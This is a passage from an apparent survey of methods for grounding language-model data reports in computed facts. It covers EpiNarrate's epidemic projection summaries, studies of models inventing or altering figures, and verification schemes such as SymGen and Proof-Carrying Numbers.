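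The reductions probably overstate what repairs would achieve on ordinary tables. The researchers chose the texts because T5 had made mistakes in them, and some of those mistakes might have disappeared after any change to the input. The 40 tables for Llama 2 were difficult cases from the same set. One researcher marked most of the errors, and two others marked a sample of 60 texts, with substantial agreement. Some repairs also simplified the task. The corrected Alaska table, for example, left out the minor candidates.

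The repaired tables led to more texts that were accurate but incomplete. With Llama 2 13B, error-free texts rose from 5 to 23 out of 40, but texts that left out part of the input without making an error also rose, from 4 to 8. Reiter writes in *Well structured input data helps LLMs* that the cause is unclear. Reiter also argues that good structure will remain useful because the principles of database design have hardly changed in decades, while advice about prompts can go out of date within a month.

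These results fit those of Yang and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B misread tables about as often in JSON as in Markdown. Both formats kept each value separate and attached to its heading, so switching formats added no information. The Aberdeen repairs supplied missing labels and separated values that shared a cell. Satyrn's sentences also supply labels, which is probably a large part of the reason they helped Mistral so much.

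### Commercial products that compute first

Tableau Pulse, part of Salesforce's Tableau software for charts and business data, closely resembles Satyrn. It tracks figures such as sales or customer losses and sends users short written updates. According to Tableau, statistical models detect facts about each figure, such as a change since the previous period, an unusual value or the largest contributors to a total. The software ranks the facts by their effect on the figure, and a language model then summarises the most relevant ones.

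Salesforce's *Developing reliable LLM-powered insight summarization for Tableau Pulse* explains that the developers first gave the model the numbers and their descriptions directly. The model sometimes changed, omitted or repeated values, confused facts about the same measure over different periods, and had trouble when one result was good news and another was bad. The developers then added a step that uses templates to turn the facts into sentences, and the model made fewer factual errors. This matches the Satyrn result on a real product, though Salesforce gives no error rates. It reports more than 70% positive feedback from users, but this is a poor measure of accuracy because most readers will not check the figures.

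Tableau says its software also checks the finished text and asks the model to write the summary again if a name or value does not match. The company warns that no technology is foolproof. A check of names and values could still pass a phrase such as GPT-4's "middle range" for rents in Los Angeles.

The newer conversational version divides the work the same way. Tableau's *Conversational AI Anyone Can Use, Answers Everyone Can Trust* (2026) states that the product "does not ask the LLM to perform math calculations or query data". A separate service does the calculations, using definitions that the customer's analysts have approved, and the LLM explains the results.

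Tableau Pulse and Satyrn are also not fully independent inventions, since both have links to Narrative Science, a company founded in 2010 to turn data into written reports. Kris Hammond, one of Satyrn's developers, was one of the two Northwestern inventors behind the company. Salesforce bought it in 2021, according to Northwestern University's *Narrative Science*, and VentureBeat's *Salesforce Tableau looks beyond business intelligence dashboards with AI powered Pulse* traces part of Pulse's approach to that purchase.

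GoodData, another maker of business dashboards, also separates computing from wording. According to its *Summarize Visualizations and Dashboards with AI Assistant*, the assistant summarises results that the dashboard has already computed and does not start a new calculation. Where possible, the software also replaces relative periods such as "last 7 days" with actual dates before the model writes the summary, so the model does not have to work out the dates itself.

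## EpiNarrate: summaries of epidemic projections too large to read

Satyrn reports on one subject and one measure at a time, so its developers could list the useful facts in advance. Projections of an epidemic under several vaccination policies allow far more comparisons than anyone would list by hand. In July 2026, Datta and colleagues published EpiNarrate, which uses code to search such projections for valid comparisons and then has a language model write a short summary for policymakers. They compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, much stronger models than those in the Satyrn study.

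The data come from the Scenario Modeling Hub (2024), a US network of research teams that all model the same set of possible futures. The hub combines their results, and its experts write a page of takeaways. In its note on Round 18, for example, the hub projects 931,000 COVID-19 hospitalizations between April 2024 and April 2025 with no vaccination and fast-changing variants, and estimates that vaccinating people at high risk would prevent 76,000 of them. According to Loo (2025), the hub produced this round ahead of the June 2024 discussions of the committee that advises the US government on vaccines.

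Each round is much too large for a prompt. Datta and colleagues describe five scenarios, three outcomes, four population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 quantiles. A quantile is a level that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. They put the total at about 1.6 million values, but the product is more than twice that:

5 × 3 × 4 × 50 × 52 × 23 = 3,588,000

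The EpiNarrate paper lists only two outcomes, two age groups and 51 places in its experiments, which would make about 1.2 million values. Even that many would overflow a context window of a million tokens at one token per value.

### Sorting and combining the scenarios

Nande, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination*, describe the five scenarios of Round 19. Scenario A has no vaccination, and the other four combine two choices:

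| | Usual start (mid-August) | Early start (late June) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate high-risk people | B | C |
| Vaccinate everyone eligible | D | E |

EpiNarrate first uses a language model to split each scenario into attributes, based on the hub's written descriptions. The model labels the group to vaccinate as the primary attribute, because each group is a different policy, and the start date as a modifier, because it is a detail of a policy. Datta and colleagues call the result a partial order, in which "high-risk people, early start" belongs under "high-risk people" but the groups are not ranked against each other.

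Code then forms every combination of scenarios. Five scenarios make 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, counting single scenarios. For each combination, age group and outcome, the code stores the lowest, highest and mean of the scenarios' median projections. The row for B and C together describes vaccinating high-risk people, averaged over the two start dates. Because the code uses only medians, these rows omit the uncertainty shown by the other quantiles.

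### Comparing like with like

Many of the possible comparisons would mislead. If deaths are lower in E than in B, the cause could be the wider campaign or the earlier start. EpiNarrate's comparison grammar is a set of three rules that decide which comparisons the code may compute:

| Rule | What it allows | Example from Round 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal pair | Two vaccination scenarios that differ in exactly one attribute | B with C, which differ only in start date |
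| Grouped counterfactual | No vaccination against a group of scenarios that share a primary attribute and vary only in modifiers | A with B and C together |
| Balanced groups | Two groups that differ in one attribute and have the same mix of the others | B and C with D and E, since each group has one usual and one early start |

For each allowed comparison, the code calculates the percentage change from one side to the other.

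Under the grouped rule, the code should never average B with D, because they vaccinate different people. Yet the published table compares A with B and D together, and with C and E together. The summary attributes the resulting 16.7% reduction in deaths to the usual start date "alone", but that figure is the effect of vaccinating on that schedule, averaged over two policies, compared with not vaccinating at all.

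### Choosing facts by how surprising they are

EpiNarrate has a separate method for findings about individual states, which a national summary would miss. It looks for values that differ from what the totals would lead someone to expect. Suppose the shop has two branches:

| | Umbrellas | Hats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main branch | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Small branch | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

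Someone who knows only the totals would expect the small branch, with a third of all sales, to sell a third of the umbrellas, or 50. It sold 70, which is more surprising than the main branch's 80. The expected values form the maximum-entropy table, which spreads the sales as evenly as the totals allow and so assumes nothing beyond them. *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) applies the same idea to words in documents. Two common words appear together in many documents just because both are common, so the pairing is not very meaningful.

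To find the expected values, the code fills every cell with the same number, scales the rows to match their totals, then scales the columns, and repeats until both match. It scores each cell as

z = (M − F) / √(F(1 − p))

where M is the actual value, F is the expected value and p is the cell's share of its row's expected total. The small branch's umbrellas score (70 − 50) / √(50 × 0.5) = 4.0, and the main branch's score −2.8.

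In EpiNarrate, the rows are states and the columns are measures such as hospitalizations per 100,000 people. The expected values match the totals for ten federal regions and for types of measure. The formula suits counts, but these columns hold rates and percentages, so the scores are better for ranking facts than for judging how unlikely each one is.

Datta and colleagues had an epidemiologist score each of the 15 highest-ranked facts out of five. The average was 3.0. Five facts scored 4 and none scored 5, so about a third were interesting enough to keep. Some low marks were for the wording. For instance, the epidemiologist objected that the text of a fact about West Virginia's hospitalizations gave no number for comparison and did not name the vaccination policy.

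The three top-ranked facts are nearly the same finding. People aged 65 and over account for 86% of projected deaths in Alaska, 85% in New Mexico and 87% in Mississippi. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (2019) describes how to avoid such repetition by updating the expected values after choosing each pattern, so that anything the chosen patterns already imply is no longer surprising. EpiNarrate instead ranks every cell against one fixed table and limits how many facts can come from the same column.

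The text also compares these facts with a national baseline of 75–80%, which is a historical range, not the national share in the same projections. In Round 18, the Scenario Modeling Hub projected that without vaccination, 87% of US deaths would be among people 65 and over. If the national share was similar in Round 19, Alaska's 86% is ordinary.

### The model's part, including some arithmetic

EpiNarrate uses Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, for most of its language-model steps. Gemma sorts the scenarios and works out what the columns in the data file mean. If the program fails, Gemma receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. It also describes the style of earlier expert summaries and then writes the new one. An error in sorting the scenarios would carry into the final summary, because the code would accurately compute the wrong comparison.

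Before each bullet point, Gemma must write its working in four parts: the codes of the comparisons it is using, the values copied from them, any further calculation, and a confirmation that every number in the bullet appears above. Software removes this working from the final text, keeps it as a log, and lists any comparisons that the working never cites.

The "further calculation" step leaves some arithmetic to the model, such as subtracting one projection from another or combining several results into a range. In one example, the changes in deaths were −6.6%, +0.4% and −8.4%, and the model wrote that deaths fell by 6.6% to 8.4%, which omits the increase. EpiNarrate's checker caught this mistake, but computing the range in code too could have prevented it.

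Ranges can also mislead. According to the Round 19 summary, an early start would reduce deaths by 2.0% to 2.6%. The two figures come from separate comparisons, one for each vaccination policy, but a reader could easily mistake them for a margin of error. Nande and colleagues estimate that an early start, with everyone eligible, would prevent another 15,000 hospitalizations, with an interval from −3,000 to 33,000. The evidence is therefore compatible with no benefit, which a summary of medians does not show.

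### Accuracy and coverage over three rounds

Datta and colleagues scored the national summaries for three rounds of projections. For factual accuracy, a model extracts each numerical claim and checks it against the data. For coverage, a model lists the findings in the hub's own summary and marks each one as covered, partly covered or missing:

coverage = (covered + ½ × partly covered) / all findings

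In Round 19, EpiNarrate covered four of seven findings fully and three partly, which gives 5.5/7, or about 0.78.

| Round | EpiNarrate's supported claims | GPT-5.5's supported claims | EpiNarrate's coverage | GPT-5.5's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100% of 30 | 100% of 13 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 89% of 34 | 88% of 28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 100% of 26 | 100% of 15 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

EpiNarrate and GPT-5.5 were almost equally accurate over the three rounds, with about 96% and 94% of their claims correct. EpiNarrate used a much smaller model but made 90 claims to GPT-5.5's 56, and it covered far more of the experts' findings in two of the three rounds. GPT-5.5's summaries were closer to the experts' in style in every round.

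Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.5. In Round 18, only 60% of its 32 claims were correct, with coverage of 0.38. In Round 17, 75% of its 23 claims were correct, with coverage of 0.25. In Round 19, it misidentified the projections as an influenza study and misstated their start by a month.

Accuracy means little without coverage. In Round 17, T5-Large, the older Google model from the Aberdeen study, scored 100% for accuracy by making a single correct claim, but its coverage was zero. Another method used the same model as EpiNarrate and planned the content before writing, but it sometimes left out which scenario a number belonged to. It once gave a projection of 1,707 deaths without naming the scenario, so the checker could not match the number to the data.

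The two perfect scores are based on too few claims to show that the systems are equally accurate. A system that made errors in 9.5% of its claims would still get 30 independent claims all right about 5% of the time. For GPT-5.5's 13 claims, the corresponding error rate is about 21%. The coverage scores are also coarse. With seven findings on the list, moving one from missing to partly covered adds 0.07, more than the gap between the two systems in Round 18.

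The coverage measure also favours the kind of content EpiNarrate produces. It counts findings about the effects of vaccination policies, the hospitalizations and deaths projected under a named scenario, and the pattern across age groups, but not descriptions of how the epidemic would develop over time. The first takeaway in the Scenario Modeling Hub's Round 18 note is that hospitalizations would start rising in late summer and peak between mid-December and mid-January. A summary could omit this without lowering its coverage score. GPT-5.5 did miss the two peaks in one projection, but comparisons between season totals would not include them either.

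Datta and colleagues also removed parts of EpiNarrate one at a time. Without the partial order, coverage in Round 19 fell from 0.78 to 0.28, although the numbers were still correct. This is the strongest evidence that the gain came from sorting the scenarios and restricting the comparisons rather than from the wording. Without the step that interprets the data columns, the program could not run reliably on different rounds.

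Removing the written working cut accuracy from 100% of 30 claims to 70% of 46. About 30 claims checked out either way, so the extra claims made without the working were mostly unsupported. The drop may also be partly an artefact of the test, because the checker searches the working for numbers and has less to search when the working is removed. The checker sometimes marks a correct derived figure as wrong because it cannot trace the calculation.

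### A reversed finding with a perfect score

Round 19's summary scored 100% for accuracy, but one of its findings is backwards. Gemma wrote that switching from vaccinating high-risk people on the usual schedule to vaccinating everyone early would increase deaths by 2.6%. According to the same summary, widening the campaign would cut deaths by 2.2% to 2.8% and starting early would cut them by 2.0% to 2.6%, so doing both should cut them by about 4% to 5%.

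Other figures in the summary suggest where the 2.6% came from. Vaccinating only high-risk people reduces deaths by 16.6% compared with no vaccination, and vaccinating everyone eligible reduces them by 18.7%. Deaths are therefore 2.6% higher under the narrower policy (83.4/81.3 = 1.026). The code had probably calculated the increase from narrowing the campaign, and Gemma attributed it to widening the campaign.

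The checker passed the sentence because it searches for the number in the comparison table, the hub's takeaways and Gemma's own working, and 2.6 was in the working. The number was correct but used in the wrong place, which reversed the policy advice. EpiNarrate gives Gemma rows of a comparison table, with codes for the groups and a signed percentage, rather than finished sentences. A data fact such as "limiting vaccination to high-risk people would raise deaths by 2.6% compared with vaccinating everyone eligible" would have made this mistake much less likely.

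The codes in the log should help a reader find such errors, but in the published example they lead to the wrong rows. The summary cites comparison GC_006 for high-risk vaccination, while the published table lists GC_006 as the comparison for an early start. The summary and the table may come from different runs of the program.

A program can test the whole statement instead of searching for its numbers. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four open models to write 20 statements about each of 100 small invented tables, for example that most people over 70 are retired. A language model turned each statement into a short Python test without seeing the table's values, and software then ran the test on the table. Llama 3.1 8B's statements referred only to columns and values in the table, but just 48.7% of them were true. The largest model, OpenAI's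 gpt-oss-120b, did best, and human annotators agreed with the tests on 97.5% of its statements.

### Was GPT-5.5 given a fair chance?

Datta and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude only a random sample of rows, balanced across scenarios, outcomes, age groups and places, with three of the 23 quantiles and none of the computed comparisons. GPT-5.5's summary could therefore miss a finding because the relevant rows were not in its prompt. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from doing the arithmetic in code and how much from access to the full data. Giving GPT-5.5 the same short table of comparisons would have separated the two. So would letting it query the full file, since the models that Song and colleagues tested got every task right when they could run Python.

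Models also make mistakes in reports on much smaller tables. *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) tested 20 models on 386 report-writing tasks with business tables averaging 285 rows. Three code-writing models each queried the source table to check the figures, and a figure passed if at least two of them agreed with it to within 1%. This check found numerical errors in 38.5% of the reports. The rate covers all the models, so it does not show how often the best one fails.

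GPT-5.5 improved in accuracy as well as coverage when it used ComInsight, a system Lin, Liu and Tang (2026) designed for ordinary business databases in *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation*. ComInsight fills in query templates for eight patterns, such as maximums, group averages and trends, and discards about 85% of the results as insignificant or uninteresting. It links related findings in a graph, and GPT-5.5 merges each group of linked findings into a larger conclusion and writes the report. On a set of industrial tables, numerical accuracy was 26.48 points higher than when GPT-5.5 worked from the tables directly, and coverage rose from 49.75% to 73.73%. Those reports are article-length, so GPT-5.5 may have had to include more figures than the 13 to 28 in its epidemic summaries.

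It is unclear how much of that improvement came from computing the facts first. When Lin and colleagues removed the merging step and had GPT-5.5 join the computed findings into a report, the average score was 64.61%, the same as GPT-5.5 scored without ComInsight. Either the computed findings made no difference by themselves, or the paper reports one run's result in both places, in which case the experiment never tested what the findings contribute without merging.

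## SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers: tying each printed figure to its source

A model that receives computed figures still has to use them correctly. GPT-4 did so in Satyrn's report on Oregon, while Gemma put a correct 2.6% into a sentence about the wrong vaccination policy. Two studies from September 2026 measured how closely models keep to the information in their prompts. Large open models rarely departed from it, but small models with extra training in financial writing invented amounts of money in most of their summaries, even when the prompt contained the right ones. SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers rely less on the model's copying because software inserts or checks each figure.

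### Facts that conflict with the training text

A model might change a figure because it saw a different one in training, as could happen after a statistics office revises a growth rate. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* cites research in which a model received an altered drug dose and sometimes replaced it with another.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on this problem. They took questions about local topics in the Czech Republic and Slovakia and used a language model to turn each question and its answer into triples. A triple is a record with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a battle, its date and a year. They then made false versions by swapping in other real names and values of the same kind, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones.

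This gave 2,847 sets of one to nine triples. Each model put every set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt told the model to use only the given facts and to keep all numbers, dates and values exactly as they were. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and took off points for omissions and unsupported claims. These are the scores for six of the nine models:

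| Model | All sets | One triple | Four to nine triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.90 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.77 | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.46 | 4.67 | 4.21 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.25 |

Qwen3.5 122B's average of 4.90 is 0.10 below a perfect score. Since a flawed text loses between one and four points, between 2.5% and 10% of its texts had a fault. The same reasoning gives 1% to 4% for gpt-oss-120b. These faults include omissions and lapses into the wrong language, so the share of texts with a wrong number is lower.

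The small models' averages are low mainly because of Upper Sorbian, in which they often failed to write a sentence and scored 1.43. In English they scored 4.70, and the two largest models scored 4.97. Most models also scored lower as the number of triples grew, which matters for reports because their prompts can contain many facts, such as the nine in Satyrn's prompt for Oregon.

To see whether false facts caused more errors, Kochelka and colleagues compared the 912 sets that existed in all three versions. False facts lowered the score by only 0.049 points and fictional ones by 0.030. When DeepSeek V4 Pro did the scoring instead, false facts lowered it by 0.177 points. DeepSeek was less reliable, matching a human annotator's score on 48.1% of 108 held-out texts, against 71.3% for Kimi.

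Even Kimi's small penalty may come from the judge. On texts that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. This 0.19-point difference is larger than the penalty.

The test could also understate the problem, because a model can resist a false fact only if it recognises it as false. When asked to sort the sets into true, false and fictional, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, and the small ones did about as well as guessing. Models might resist more when they know the facts better, such as the revenue of a famous company. But the two largest models scored almost the same on sets they had judged false (4.92) as on sets they had judged true (4.94), so disbelief doesn't seem to have affected them much.

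There were still individual failures. One false set dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague, to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, instead of the one in its prompt. It also refused to give 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, who was not yet born. The refusal would alert a reader, but nothing in the text would show the change to 1620. Adding an instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, however implausible, changed the average score by only 0.012 points.

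### Fine-tuned models that kept inventing figures

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of their own examples, so that it writes in the style of their industry. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how this affects the numbers a model writes. They made two main versions of Mistral-7B. They trained both on 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks, and trained one of them on an additional 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

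Each version summarised 240 passages, of which 160 were artificial and 80 came from US companies' annual filings. Half of the passages contained amounts of money, and some of the others contained percentages. A program flagged every summary that contained an amount of money it could not trace to the passage.

| Model | Flagged, no amounts in the passage | Flagged, amounts in the passage |
|---|---|---|
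| Original Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Trained on writing, concepts and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for reports based on data facts, because it shows the results when the model had real figures to use. These figures helped the version trained only on writing, but it still invented amounts in more than two thirds of its summaries.

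The 11.7% for the original model is mostly false alarms, in which the model had copied an amount correctly from a filing. Two people checked a sample of outputs, and six of the program's seven false alarms in that sample came from the original model, so the rates for the fine-tuned versions are probably about right. The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 98% for the version with calculations, but the counts in the paper's tables come to 90.8%.

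The same invented amounts often appeared in summaries of unrelated passages. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the version trained on writing, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those by the version with calculations. One passage gave a 142% rise in a company's data centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%, while the version trained on writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

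Li and Liu conclude that the training taught the model what a financial summary usually contains, and that the model then included those items even when the passage did not contain them. Training on calculations improved the model's arithmetic but made this problem worse. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the original model got none right. However, the version trained on both calculations and writing had the highest overall rate of invented amounts.

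To check whether the extra calculations were responsible, and not just the extra training, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate was lower, at 64.6%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because that version often repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit, which left it less room to invent anything.

The study used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it briefly on artificial examples, so its error rates can't be used to predict how GPT-5.5 or Claude would behave. The model invented almost no amounts before this training, so the danger comes from the training. A company that fine-tunes a model on old reports should therefore test it on passages with known figures before using it. Li and Liu also suggest inserting numbers into the text directly from the source.

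### SymGen: the model names a field and software prints the value

A low average error rate is not enough for a reader who relies on one particular figure. Aivin Solatorio argues in the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* that a policymaker or journalist needs to know whether the number on the screen matches the official one. Binding addresses this by linking each printed number to a stored value.

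Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, bind numbers with a method called SymGen, short for symbolically grounded generation. The model receives the data as a list of named fields. Wherever its text needs a value, it writes the field's name in double curly braces, and a program then replaces the name with the value. For the shop, the fields might be:

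```
total_sales: 1,687
q2_sales: 389
q3_sales: 455
q3_rise: 17.0
```

The model would write:

```
Sales for 2025 came to ${{ total_sales }} thousand. They rose
{{ q3_rise }}% from the second quarter to the third.
```

The reader would see "Sales for 2025 came to $1,687 thousand. They rose 17.0% from the second quarter to the third." The model never writes the digits, so it can't turn 17.0 into 17.9. The program also records which field each number came from, so a reader can hover over 17.0 to see the field and find it in the table.

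The model can also write a formula between the braces. Given only the quarterly figures, it could write the rise as `(q3_sales - q2_sales) / q2_sales * 100`, and the program would do the arithmetic. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school mathematics problems in which one number had been replaced by a large random one. GPT-4 solved 64.0% of them by writing out its reasoning in words, 75.0% with SymGen's formulas and 79.5% by writing a complete program. The model can still choose the wrong formula, however. If it divides by `q3_sales`, the program will print the wrong figure, 14.5%.

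#### What the references cost

A model might write worse prose when it has to mix field names into its sentences. In tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the effect depended on the data. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written text, GPT-4's biographies of fictional people scored 36.8 with references and 32.4 without. For summaries of basketball games, whose data average 644 fields, the score fell from 9.1 to 7.0 with references. Having GPT-4 write an ordinary summary first and then add the references brought the score back to 8.3 but used roughly twice as many tokens. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality because a good summary can use different words, but there is no sign of a large loss in these scores.

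A reference can also fail. If the model names a field that does not exist, the program prints "undefined", and if the model makes a syntax error, the whole text can be lost. At least one reference failed in up to 4% of the texts, depending on the model and the prompt.

References did more harm when the model had to compare values. On 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 93.75% of the time in ordinary text and 65.63% with references. With references, it would name the right fields and then pick the wrong one as the largest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggest that references make it harder for the model to identify the highest value, since its own text contains names instead of digits. GPT-4's rate fell much less, from 93.75% to 87.50%. In a report, a model that writes `q2_sales` and `q3_sales` instead of their values could likewise choose wrongly between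 "rose" and "fell".

#### Do the references point to the right field?

A reference can point to the wrong field and still print the right number, for example when two players each scored 30 points. Three of the researchers therefore checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games, and judged 99.77% of GPT-3.5's and 99.52% of GPT-4's correct.

The SymGen paper compared this with a simple program that searches finished text for each field's value and links every match to that field. The program was right only 35.40% of the time on GPT-3.5's text and 46.10% on GPT-4's, because the same number appears many times in a basketball table. EpiNarrate's checker had the same weakness. Links that the model makes while writing are far more reliable than those a program adds afterwards by matching values.

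Even at 99.52% per reference, about 9% of reports with 20 references would contain a wrong one if the errors are independent.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether the links help people find errors. They recruited 60 people online and showed each of them four game summaries beside the data, two with links and two without. On average, half of the summaries contained one planted error, made by replacing a reference with another whose value was within two units. In one practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and the link on the 38 led to his team's three-point percentage.

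With links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, about 20% less. They felt more confident in their answers but were no better at finding the errors, even though the links exposed them. The time saved is useful to anyone who checks many reports, but the extra confidence is a reason for caution.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers: the model writes the value and software checks it

Proof-Carrying Numbers, which Solatorio developed at the World Bank in 2025, lets the model write the digits itself but requires it to tag each number. Software then compares each tagged number with the stored value before the text reaches the reader.

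The stored record, called a claim, has seven parts:

claim = ⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, v\*, unit, metadata⟩

Here v\* is the stored value, and the metadata might give the dataset version. For growth in the Philippines in 2024, the indicator is GDP growth, the entity is the Philippines, the time is 2024 and the unit is per cent. These parts closely match those of a data fact, so a program that computes data facts could issue a claim with each one.

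In the published example, a chatbot looks up the growth rate in the World Bank's database and gets 5.69201612823412, with the identifier 0328. Its instructions require it to put every number from the database inside a tag with the identifier:

```
<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>
```

#### Four ways for a number to match

Let v̂ be the number in the tag, converted to the claim's unit. The application or the data provider chooses which of four rules to allow, and v̂ passes if it satisfies any allowed rule.

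| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v̂ = v\* | 5.7 matches a stored 5.7 |
| Rounded, to d decimal places | round_d(v̂) = round_d(v\*) | 5.7 matches a stored 5.692 when d = 1 |
| Alias | v̂ × s = v\* for some permitted scale s | "412 thousand" matches a stored 412,000 |
| Tolerance | \|v̂ − v\*\| ≤ max(δ, ρ\|v\*\|), and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 1,700" matches a stored 1,687 when ρ = 1% |

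The tolerance rule allows a difference of up to δ, a fixed margin, or ρ, a proportion of the stored value, whichever is larger. For the shop's total of 1,687, a ρ of 1% allows a difference of 16.87. "About 1,700" differs by 13, so it passes, but "1,700" without "about" does not.

Solatorio suggests that data providers publish the rule along with the data. A hospital might require exact doses, while a statistics agency might allow growth rates rounded to one decimal place.

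The software then displays each number in one of three states. A Verified number matched its claim and gets a tick, with source details available. A Flagged number has a tag but failed the check, and gets a warning. A Bare number has no tag, so it appears without a mark. The display software adds the tick, so a model cannot produce a false mark by writing its own tick or the word "verified".

In the published example, the chatbot correctly rounded 5.69201612823412 to 5.69%, but the application showed a warning because it allowed only exact matches. Such a strict rule would flag many correct figures, and readers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

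### What the tick guarantees

Solatorio proves that every number marked Verified matches a claim under the chosen rules. The proof is short because the software marks a number only after finding such a match. Stricter rules can remove marks but never add them, and checking is very fast because the software looks up each claim by its identifier. These properties hold whatever model writes the text, but their usefulness to a reader depends on what the rules compare.

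Loose rounding weakens the guarantee even for the value. In Solatorio's example, the rule rounds to whole numbers, so a printed 6 passes for the Philippines' stored growth rate of 5.7. But the formula rounds the printed number as well as the stored one, so 6.4 would also be marked as verified. It would be safer to require the printed number to equal the rounded stored value, v̂ = round_d(v\*), which accepts 6 but not 6.4.

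None of the four rules checks what the number refers to in the sentence. The claim records that 5.7% belongs to the Philippines in 2024, but the software compares only the values (and, for the tolerance rule, looks for a word like "about"). If the model writes that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and attaches the Philippine tag, the software still gives the number a tick. A reader who opened the source details could notice the wrong country.

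The published answer has a milder fault of this kind. It calls the growth rate "projected", although the record does not mark it as a projection. The warning beside the figure was only about the rounding.

For each of the shop's wrong sentences, the table compares the result under SymGen, where the model names a field, with the result under Proof-Carrying Numbers, using a rule that allows one decimal place.

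| Wrong sentence | SymGen | Proof-Carrying Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "Second-quarter sales were $398 thousand." | Cannot happen if the model uses a reference | Warning |
| "Sales peaked in the fourth quarter at $455 thousand." | Prints normally | Tick |
| "Sales fell 17.0% from the second quarter to the third." | Prints normally | Tick |
| "Sales rose 14.5% from the second quarter to the third." | Can happen if the model writes the formula | Warning, if the model tags it as the rise |
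| "Online orders made up 38% of sales." | Prints as ordinary text | No mark |

Both methods deal well with miscopied digits, but neither stops a correct number from appearing in the wrong place, which was the most frequent error in the company summaries that Cao and colleagues examined. Proof-Carrying Numbers even adds a tick to such a sentence. Solatorio warns that readers may take the tick to cover the whole statement, and the confidence of participants in SymGen's study suggests this worry is justified.

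Software could close part of the gap by searching the sentence for the values in the claim's country and year fields and withholding the tick when either is missing or another country appears. This would catch the Indonesian sentence, but it would also reject correct sentences that say "the country" or "last year".

The protocol also covers only stored values, and Solatorio leaves ratios and totals calculated from several claims to future work. An application that computes data facts beforehand can avoid this limit by storing the shop's 17.0% as a separate claim. The tick would then mean only that the model had copied the computed figure.

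### How often do models tag their numbers?

Both methods depend on the model using references or tags. SymGen's 99% accuracy covers only the references that the models wrote. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did not report what share of the numbers in the summaries had a reference, so a model that typed half of its numbers directly could have scored just as well.

Solatorio writes that early experiments with Proof-Carrying Numbers, using prompting or light fine-tuning, gave "reasonable recall", but gives no figures. Recall here is the share of numbers from the data that the model tags. In the World Bank's article, Solatorio acknowledges that a model may ignore the tagging format even when told to use it. An organisation therefore has no published rate for either method from which to estimate how many of its figures would go unchecked.

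The World Bank nevertheless offers the protocol as working JavaScript and Python packages, with ready-made settings for Data360, its data platform. According to the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, the Data360 chatbot can optionally mark which figures came from the database and which from the model alone. Logs from such a chatbot would be a good way to measure how often numbers are tagged, because a program could count the numbers and tags in each answer.

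The same count could protect readers directly if software found every string of digits without a tag and sent the text back to the model, or to a person, before readers saw it. An invented "38% of sales" with no tag would then stop the report. So would dates, page numbers and other harmless figures, unless the software had a list of exceptions. The check would also miss claims with no digits, such as "sales almost doubled".

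## Claim-locked reporting: fixing what may be said before the model writes

SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers can make sure that a printed number matches a stored one, but neither stops a model from getting the direction of a change wrong or overstating a claim. A model can also pick different findings each time it runs, or leave out a condition. If the shop's 17.0% rise shrank to 2% after allowing for the usual summer peak, a report that gave only the 17.0% would be misleading.

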